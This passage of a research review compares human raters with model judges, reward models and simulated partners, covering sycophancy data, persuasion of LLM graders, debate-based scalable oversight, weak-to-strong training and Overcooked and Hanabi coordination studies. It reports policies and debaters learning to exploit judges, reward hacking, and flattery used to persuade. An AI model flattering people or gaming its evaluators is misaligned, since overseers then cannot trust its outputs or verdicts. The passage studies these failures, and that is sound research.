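The evidence that human raters reward flattery is less clear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and then predicted the human choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the effect was small. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favored truthful replies.

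In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The experiment tested whether a good argument for something false could convince them, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues studied than to flattery. People often cite it as evidence that raters like flattery, but the crowdworkers weren't the ones who held the misconception.

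A newer analysis by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, suggests that human raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. They had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the difference between two percentages, and a positive number means that the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one.

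| Claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment favored agreement with valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right. Invalid moral claims are a better test of whether raters favor flattery, and the two groups differed on them. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who were judging replies to their own messages, strongly preferred agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of differing values, slightly preferred disagreement. A simulated rater programmed to always prefer flattery would therefore imitate at least one of these groups poorly.

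### Who supposedly wrote the text

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that source labels affected people more clearly than they affected models. The researchers showed 505 people comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each person saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, attributing it to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. Humans with AI assistance had in fact written all the comments.

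On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of the fallacious comments at about 3.4 when the label named a human, with or without AI assistance, and between 2.4 and 2.6 when they saw one of the other two labels or no label. They rated sound comments at about 3.8 regardless of the label. People who saw either label that named a human also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

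GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels, and the labels made little difference to their ratings. Without a label, people scored sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for the other two models. The models were better than people at spotting fallacies only when a label had misled the people.

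Preference labelers usually compare anonymous outputs, so this weakness shouldn't affect most training data. It matters more in studies where raters know which text a machine wrote. In such a study, a model judge could give the right verdicts and still predict the human results poorly.

### Haste and inattention

The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but evaluators had only three. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions that untimed readers had settled. This is consistent with time pressure causing errors, but the team never varied the time limit, so the results don't show how many errors it caused.

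In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured inattention more directly. Fifty people compared AI replies and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. People noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a reply saying that the planet Venus was associated with Lucifer, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet.

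Nobody swaps answers in real labeling work, so these errors wouldn't end up in a dataset. But the result suggests that many preferences are weak enough for people to forget or abandon them within moments. There is less direct evidence on fatigue, because none of these studies was designed to measure it.

Practice may not help much either, unless raters learn whether they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. An adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them in 21% of later conversations if they had seen the correct answers along the way, and in 48% if they hadn't. Preference labelers usually get no such feedback. Flattery was the adviser's tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although the experiment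 didn't assign tactics at random.

### What fools a model judge

Model judges don't get tired, but persuasive language can sway them. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences with no mathematical content to wrong solutions of mathematics problems and had 14 language models score them from 0 to 5. One sentence said that an expert had checked the solution, and another that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. This appeal to consistency had the strongest effect. It raised GPT-3.5's average score on one set of competition problems by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models weren't clearly less susceptible, and warning the judges about persuasion only partly helped.

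These effects are small compared with the scores the judges gave wrong solutions without any persuasion. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, already gave them about 3.5 out of 5 on most of the problem sets. Some partial credit may be fair, but failing to notice the mistake distorted the scores more than the flattery did. Hwang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, which are much weaker at mathematics than current ones, and a judge that can solve the problem itself has less reason to rely on the wording. They also had no human graders, so the study doesn't show whether people would have resisted better.

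Models also yield to direct pressure. Wu gave 15 LLM judges a version of the swap test, telling each one, without pressuring it, that it had preferred the reply it rejected. Nine almost never accepted this. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and pushed the judge to change it, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models could reread their earlier answers and the human participants couldn't. When Wu removed the models' written reasoning from the conversation, the share of false descriptions that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 52%.

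A judge's instructions can also make it favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that make an LLM judge favor flattering replies. They then trained a small model against scoring guides that either emphasized or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the emphasizing guides agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing guides. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Two laboratories that use the same judge with different instructions could reach different conclusions about flattery.

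### What each kind of stand-in leaves out

A reward model trained on human labels can inherit the raters' weakness for a confident tone or a plausible argument, since both are present in the text. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human labels, scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

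Sharma and colleagues partly removed this inherited weakness by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected more truthful replies. The change is useful for a company training an assistant, but in an experiment meant to predict what human raters will reward, it makes the model less like the people it replaces.

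A reward model can't learn from circumstances that its input leaves out. If a label misled the raters or they ran out of time, the model still receives only the text and their choices, so it links those choices to something in the text. The model can also lack information the raters had, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A policy may then exploit mistakes that people wouldn't make, and the researcher can't tell these apart from human mistakes without asking people.

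How much human error affects the reward model also depends on which comparisons people get wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's data in two ways. Reversing the clearest comparisons did little damage to the reward model, while reversing the closest ones nearly ruined it. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result that errors on similar pairs did little harm. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every close comparison, which trains the reward model consistently in the wrong direction, while the vision-language model in the other study was mostly guessing. People who make the same mistake on close comparisons would be more like Wu's case.

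| Human weakness | Reward model trained on human labels | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a confident tone | Can inherit it | Not compared directly with people in these studies |
| Preferring agreement | Inherits it to the extent that its raters had it | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Trusting a source label | Can't see the label unless it is in the text | Largely absent in three models |
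| Running only a few simple tests | Can inherit the resulting verdicts | Absent if the judge runs more tests |
| Accepting a fluent wrong explanation | Inherits it | Often shares it |

Using a prompted model as the judge can make RLHF look either safer or less safe than it is with human raters. It will look safer if the judge catches errors that hurried people miss, and less safe if the policy learns that appeals to consistency earn high scores from the judge, a failure that human raters might never have allowed.

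This is hard to detect from agreement statistics. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students and three small language models whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 84% of the time. When the models answered immediately, they were right only 55% of the time, and their kappa with the students was 0.07. When they reasoned first, they were right 85% of the time and kappa rose to 0.48. But half of the answers were correct, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had a kappa of about 0.67 with the students. By that measure it would have seemed the best substitute for them, even though it shared none of their errors.

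A more useful check is to give people and the model judge the same wrong outputs, from before and after training, and compare how many each accepts. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people accepted about 30% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after. A judge that accepted 30% both times would have matched the human rate in a test run before training but missed the increase afterward.

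## Oversight experiments in which a weaker model plays the human judge

If a small model can get wrong programs past a hurried evaluator, a model that knows more than its evaluator will be even harder to check. Research on scalable oversight studies how people could supervise such models. These experiments need a judge that can't work out the answer alone, so a large gold model would be unsuitable. Researchers instead use a weaker model than the one being supervised, or an equally strong one with some of the information hidden from it.

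In these experiments, a weaker model has to pick the right answer to a question, and the researcher measures how often an oversight procedure leads it there. This makes it possible to study the gap between what a rater approves and what is true, which can't be done with a gold model because its verdict is correct by definition. But the design needs questions with known answers, and its results apply to human judges only if the same things help and mislead both people and the weaker model.

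The strong model also has to be untrustworthy in some way. If it always tried to help, the weak judge could ask for the answer and accept it, and the experiment would not test oversight. Debate solves this by making one model argue for a false answer.

### How a debate works

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that debaters trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

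*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the judging part of this with questions about science fiction stories. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens and come from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used.

1. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one. Both can read the story, but the judge can't.
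2. In each of three rounds, the debaters write up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
3. Debaters can quote the story. A program marks the quotations that match the text, and the judge's instructions are to trust only those.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right.

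### The same task with model and human judges

Khan and colleagues' main model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which also played the debaters, so the judge was weaker only because it could not see the story. The 21 human judges were selected from 30 people for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

| Help the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
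| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate helped both the model judge and the human judges most. It raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no help in each case, although the human figure for no help came from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points with the model and only 10 with people, so using the model judge made the advantage look about twice as large. The results are closer when measured by errors, since switching from consultancy to debate removed 48% of the model's mistakes and 45% of the human ones.

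Other findings differed more between human and model judges. The model was overconfident in its verdicts, while people judging debates were underconfident. This difference matters for any procedure that discards uncertain verdicts. Keeping only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%, but the same confidence from a model would not imply the same accuracy. Letting judges question the debaters did not change human accuracy but lowered the models' accuracy.

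Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. The evidence for debaters came from 20 versions, which model judges ranked with Elo ratings. People judged only a few of these, and were more accurate with the top-rated GPT-4-Turbo debaters than with Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, as the ratings would suggest. But their accuracy with Claude and GPT-3.5 was very similar, even though Claude's rating was 139 points higher, which implies that Claude would win about 69% of debates between the two. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models.

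The debaters used best-of-16 sampling with GPT-4-Turbo choosing the argument, so the human judges reached 88% accuracy on arguments selected to persuade a model. A debater optimized against human judges might have found tricks that work better on them, and their accuracy might then have been lower.

### Better debaters and harder tasks

Michael and colleagues had used only human judges. In half of their conditions the debaters were also human, mostly from New York University's debate team. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, the same 10-point gap as in the later study. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

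Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a person did. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations it had already used. Debate has little to add if judges can already catch a single dishonest expert easily. The sample was also small, with 87 debates and 76 consultancies, so the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy runs from roughly −15 to +11 points. That interval just includes an advantage as large as the one Khan and colleagues found with human judges.

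Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only model judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. Four models of varying strength judged arguments made by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images.

Debate looked much less useful when compared with a judge who answered unaided. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate made Gemma less accurate, helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Accuracy fell when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself. The large gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore depends partly on hiding the story from the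 judge.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant has an accuracy of only 50%, because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the consultant argued for its own choice of answer, which was correct for 84% of the text questions without a hidden article. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When one of two debaters defended its own choice, judges caught far more of its mistakes than in consultancy, but also rejected more of its correct answers.

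Kenton and colleagues describe their model judges as stand-ins for people and list the lack of human judges as a limitation. They also suspect that using models as judges put debate at a disadvantage, because developers train models to answer questions and seldom to judge arguments. If so, a disappointing result with a model judge may reflect the judge's training more than the value of debate.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

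In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison since then, with 507 people across several conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. No text was hidden from the judges, and they were weaker only in knowledge and reasoning.

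| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%. A researcher who had tested debate with only one of these models could have concluded that it helps, does nothing or does serious harm, depending on which one.

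Carro and colleagues take this as a warning against letting weaker models supervise stronger ones. The middle column matters more as evidence about stand-ins. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could inform them on few questions and mislead them on many. They were weaker than the debaters but not as ignorant of the answers as the human judges were. Gemma knew less, but its final accuracy was no better than chance, and Gemma 7B had also done worse with debate in Kenton and colleagues' study. A small model may be unable to follow the argument. People can follow an argument on a subject they know nothing about, and a strong model with the text hidden probably imitates that better than a small model does.

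The team tried to remove the models' head start by instructing half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. This lowered average accuracy to about 50%, but that average combined two extreme groups. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one. Afterward, the figures were 93% and 8%. The model was presumably following its instructions rather than holding a mistaken belief that the debate could correct.

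The human gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. That group began below chance, and a group that guesses twice will tend to score closer to 50% the second time. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them, one with other people and one with two language models. They started near 50%, and reading the debates raised their accuracy by 11 and 4 points before any discussion, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across all three groups is about 10 points.

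*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement between model and human judges. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Model judges without personas reached 69.8% with debate, almost exactly the human figure. Giving the models personas with human backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy to 78.5%. The personas were supposed to make the models more like the participants, but they moved the models' accuracy further from the human figure. Rahman and colleagues present the higher accuracy as good news for AI supervision, which it may be.

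None of these human studies tests the ordinary situation in which the judge knows that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that GPT-4 was correct most of the time, and gave them difficult questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments made no difference to overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues' model judges had shown a similar pattern when a debater defended its own choice. In a second study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

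Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more hopeful experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. The reanalysis showed that, on the factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they went beyond one turn of conversation. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its supervisor knows. A model judge would hide or exaggerate this problem, depending on how much its knowledge overlaps with that of the model it judges.

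### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The experiments above use models without further training, but debate is meant to provide a training signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained with debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

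In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models directly on a weak model's labels, without a debate. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. In gold-model experiments, the larger model usually provides the labels. Here, the experiment tests whether the large model reproduces the small model's mistakes or uses what it has already learned to do better than the small model.

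Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

recovered gap = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 72% when trained on the weak model's labels and 84% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the 24-point gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on standard language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and hardly ever more than 20%.

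Burns and colleagues say the design gives fast results without human participants, but they warn that a small model's errors may differ from a person's in a way that makes the results too optimistic. Language models learn from human writing, so a very capable one can probably predict what people would say, including their mistakes. If people supply the labels, the model could learn to imitate those people instead of giving its own best answer. Today's models have had no comparable training in imitating small models. In the experiments, larger student models agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded agreement.

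The design may also make the test too easy, because the large model was trained on text by people who can do the tasks. The weak labels only have to bring out an ability which that text already demonstrates. A system with abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples to learn from, and its knowledge might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison by having third-grade children label data for the strongest models.

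## Simulated partners in cooperative games and what happened with real players

A simulated partner has to act hundreds of times in a single game, while a judge in a debate only has to reach a verdict. The best-known test with such partners is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019).

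### Overcooked and the habits of self-trained agents

Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At each time step, a chef can move, stand still or interact with the object in front of it. Researchers mostly use the same five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily bump into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

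The obvious way to train an agent for a game is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. It produced superhuman agents for Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner makes the wrong move and the team gets 1 point.

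A self-trained agent can fail even if its partner makes no mistakes. In the kitchen called Coordination Ring, the chefs walk around a narrow loop, and it doesn't matter which way they go as long as they go the same way. Suppose a game yields 10 soups if their directions match and 2 if they collide. An agent early in training goes clockwise with probability p, and so does its copy. The expected numbers of soups are

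clockwise: 10p + 2(1 − p)

counterclockwise: 2p + 10(1 − p)

When the agent goes clockwise with probability p = 0.5, both directions yield the same number of soups on average. If p rises to 0.55 by chance, clockwise yields 6.4 soups and counterclockwise 5.6, so training increases p until the agent always goes clockwise. It then makes 10 soups with its copy, but an average of only 6 with a person who is equally likely to go either way. An agent that watched its partner and followed would make 10 with anyone, but self-play never rewards watching because the copy never goes the other way.

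Carroll and colleagues saw this when agents played with real people. In any given part of the ring, a self-trained agent would usually move in only one direction, and it kept colliding with the human player until the human gave way.

### A partner cloned from recorded games

To train an agent to play with people, Carroll and colleagues first needed a simulated human partner. They recorded pairs of crowdworkers playing in each kitchen, and discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could score alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They then used behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other forever, so the team made each clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

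The recordings were split in half, and a clone was trained on each half. One clone served as a training partner for a new agent. The other took the place of the human in the tests, so the agent was never tested with the clone it had trained with.

The self-trained agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with the test clone. They struggled even to match the training clone, which had only learned to imitate people. The agent trained with a clone did far better than the self-trained ones.

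Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with a single type of agent. The clone-trained agent beat both kinds of self-trained agent in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against plain self-play), but it was smaller than in simulation.

One likely reason is that people learned to work around the self-trained agents. In Cramped Room, such an agent always delivered soup by the same route, even with someone standing in the way. People noticed this and moved out of the way, which the clone couldn't do. The clone-trained agent gained less from human flexibility because its partners had less to work around.

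The two tests also didn't use identical agents. After the human study, the team improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but didn't repeat the study. This could explain some of the difference between the results with simulated partners and those with people.

The result with human players also depends on which games are counted. Many participants knew their partner was an AI and spent the game getting in its way, apparently to see what would break it. The researchers removed 41 games, including both these and broken ones. With all of them included, the agent's lead over plain self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding people who weren't trying is defensible if the question is how well the agent cooperates. But real players do test AIs this way, and a simulated partner cloned from cooperating humans won't reproduce that behavior.

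A second experiment used planning algorithms in place of trained agents and showed how badly planning can fail when the model of the partner is slightly wrong. A planner given an exact model of the test clone did well in both kitchens tested. When it planned with the other clone as its model, it got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. The loops persisted partly because the team had removed all randomness from the clones to make planning feasible.

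### Many partners instead of one human model

Carroll and colleagues noted that their clone behaves more randomly than a self-trained agent, so it might have helped only by exposing the trainee to more situations, rather than by resembling people. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found evidence for something close to it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

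Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to cooperate without using human data. It first trains 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds, and keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learns to play well with all 96. Agents trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise, and the less-trained versions add different levels of skill.

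The new agent outperformed a clone-trained agent even when the partner was another clone. In a test with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents, it also made significantly more deliveries than every rival (p < 0.001).

Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from training cut the agent's deliveries with the clone from 10.6 to 4.7, and the agent also did significantly worse with people. This supports using a clone in ablations, at least when the effect is very large. The team used only the clone to settle finer questions, such as how many partners to train. Going from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, while 128 gave 10.8, so the team chose 32.

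People clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to one trained in a group of 32 learning agents (p = 0.003), even though the two made about the same number of deliveries with human partners. Tests with simulated partners could not have measured this preference, because those partners have no opinions to report.

All 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play still learned from the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is a problem, using a kitchen where a soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points but the tomatoes are a long walk away. Every self-trained partner learned to cook only onions, so the agent trained with them learned to make only onion soup. If a person who prefers tomatoes puts two in the pot, the agent adds an onion, and the mixed soup earns nothing because it matches no order.

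Yu and colleagues gave their simulated partners private goals. Each partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁ × (onions placed in a pot) + w₂ × (tomatoes placed in a pot) + …

The weights come from a short list, such as −10, 0 and 10. A partner with −10 for onions and 10 for tomatoes learns to cook with tomatoes and avoid onions. The team trained 36 partners with random weights, kept the 18 whose behavior differed most, and added 18 that play for the ordinary score.

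To test the resulting agent, they paired it with the 2019 clones, simple scripts with strong preferences, and 60 volunteers divided among five kitchens.

| Kitchen | With clones | With scripted partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Ahead (300 against 292 for the best rival) | Ahead with one script, level with another | Level |
| Coordination Ring | Level | Slightly ahead or level | Level |
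| Counter Circuit | Level (107 against 109) | Ahead with both scripts | Ahead |
| Distant Tomato | No clone exists | Far ahead (278 against 23 with a tomato-only script) | Level when people chose onions; fewer spoiled soups |
| Many Orders | No clone exists | Ahead with one script, level with another | Ahead (383 against 324) |

Tests with the clones suggested that the new agent would help in Asymmetric Advantages and make no difference in Counter Circuit. With people, it helped in Counter Circuit and made no difference in Asymmetric Advantages. Tests with the scripts better predicted where the agent would help, but they overstated how much. With the tomato-only script, it scored over ten times as much as its rivals. With people, it put the wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with about 0.4 for the others, and it was the only agent that ever added a tomato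 correctly. Few people behave as rigidly as a script. The human results are also rough, because each kitchen had only about 12 volunteers.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, looked for the partners an agent handles worst. Simply searching for low scores doesn't work, because the search finds partners that stand in a corner and do nothing. Their method, GOAT, looks for high regret instead:

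regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

A partner's regret is its score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that stands in the corner scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 50 with the agent has a regret of 150, which means it can cooperate but the agent hasn't learned to cooperate with it. To avoid partners that sabotage the game, GOAT searches only among those produced by a generative model trained on recordings of simulated players cooperating.

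With a cloned partner, GOAT clearly beat its rivals in both kitchens. In tests with 40 people, it won by 38% in the harder kitchen, which offers a choice of ingredients, but in Counter Circuit it was statistically level with two older methods, MEP and GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three had nearly reached the maximum there. That is possible, but the tests with the clone at least overstated GOAT's lead in that kitchen.

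The statistical significance of the human results is also doubtful. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which are hard to get from 40 people playing six rounds each unless the test treated many moments from the same game as independent observations.

Later human studies don't settle how GOAT and GAMMA compare. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), where players couldn't see the whole kitchen, 48 of 66 people ranked a new agent first, 10 chose GAMMA and 8 chose GOAT. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 people and found that an agent which infers its partner's strategy outscored GAMMA. For that test, the researchers slowed the agents to human speed. This difference in speed between people and programs is easy to miss when the partner is simulated.

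### Hanabi, where scores and preferences came apart

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They build five colored piles from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give only a limited number of hints, each naming a color or a number. Good players infer more from a hint than it states, so conventions matter even more than in Overcooked. Some self-trained agents used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired.

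Researchers call this kind of test cross-play. It pairs agents that never trained together and serves as a cheap substitute for a test with people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected published scores in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*:

| Agent | With its own copy | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an added training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
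| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Other-Play shuffles interchangeable labels, such as card colors, during training so that agents can't develop codes like the red hint. The last two agents ranked in the same order in cross-play as with human partners, but their cross-play scores were nearly equal, while one scored over 6 points more than the other with humans. The scores come from different studies with different conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

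Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 29 people, who played three games with Other-Play, a learned agent, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Nobody knew which partner was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular. Instead, the scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.71), and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. According to MIT's account of the study, participants found Other-Play unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well.

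A sample of 29 can't rule out a modest difference in score. The preference is harder to dismiss, and a larger follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), supports it. In that study, a team's score predicted people's preferences less well than several measures taken without people, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. Simulated tests can therefore help predict what people will like, but the final score is the wrong measure to use.

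### Why a clone is a poor copy of a player

The clones in these experiments have fixed habits, while people learn as they play. In the study by Siu and colleagues, scores rose significantly between the first set of three games and the second, whichever agent people played with first. Testing an agent only with a clone doesn't measure how easily people learn to play with it, and the agent can't learn from a clone how to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

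A clone is also trained only on the situations in its recordings. Suppose it makes an odd move in 1% of steps. Over a 400-step game, the chance that it makes none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. An odd move may put it in a position no recorded player was in, where its next move is close to a guess, so errors accumulate. Playing with an AI makes this worse, because all the recordings show people playing with people.

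Yu and colleagues compared the 2019 clones with the recordings of human games they were trained on. For each game, they calculated each player's share of the cooking and of the deliveries. The human games ranged from players who did nearly everything to players who specialized, and the clones' games covered only part of that range. This is to be expected when a single network is trained on many players, since it learns a blend of their styles.

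More data improves simulated partners but doesn't fix all their failures. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) created simulated human partners for Hanabi from a much larger collection of games. Plain clones still scored zero in 11% to 76% of games with their own copies, depending on the clone. The researchers then trained the clones further by self-play, with a constraint that kept them close to human play, and zero scores fell to under 0.4%. However, part of the partner's behavior now comes from self-play, the method that produces inhuman conventions.

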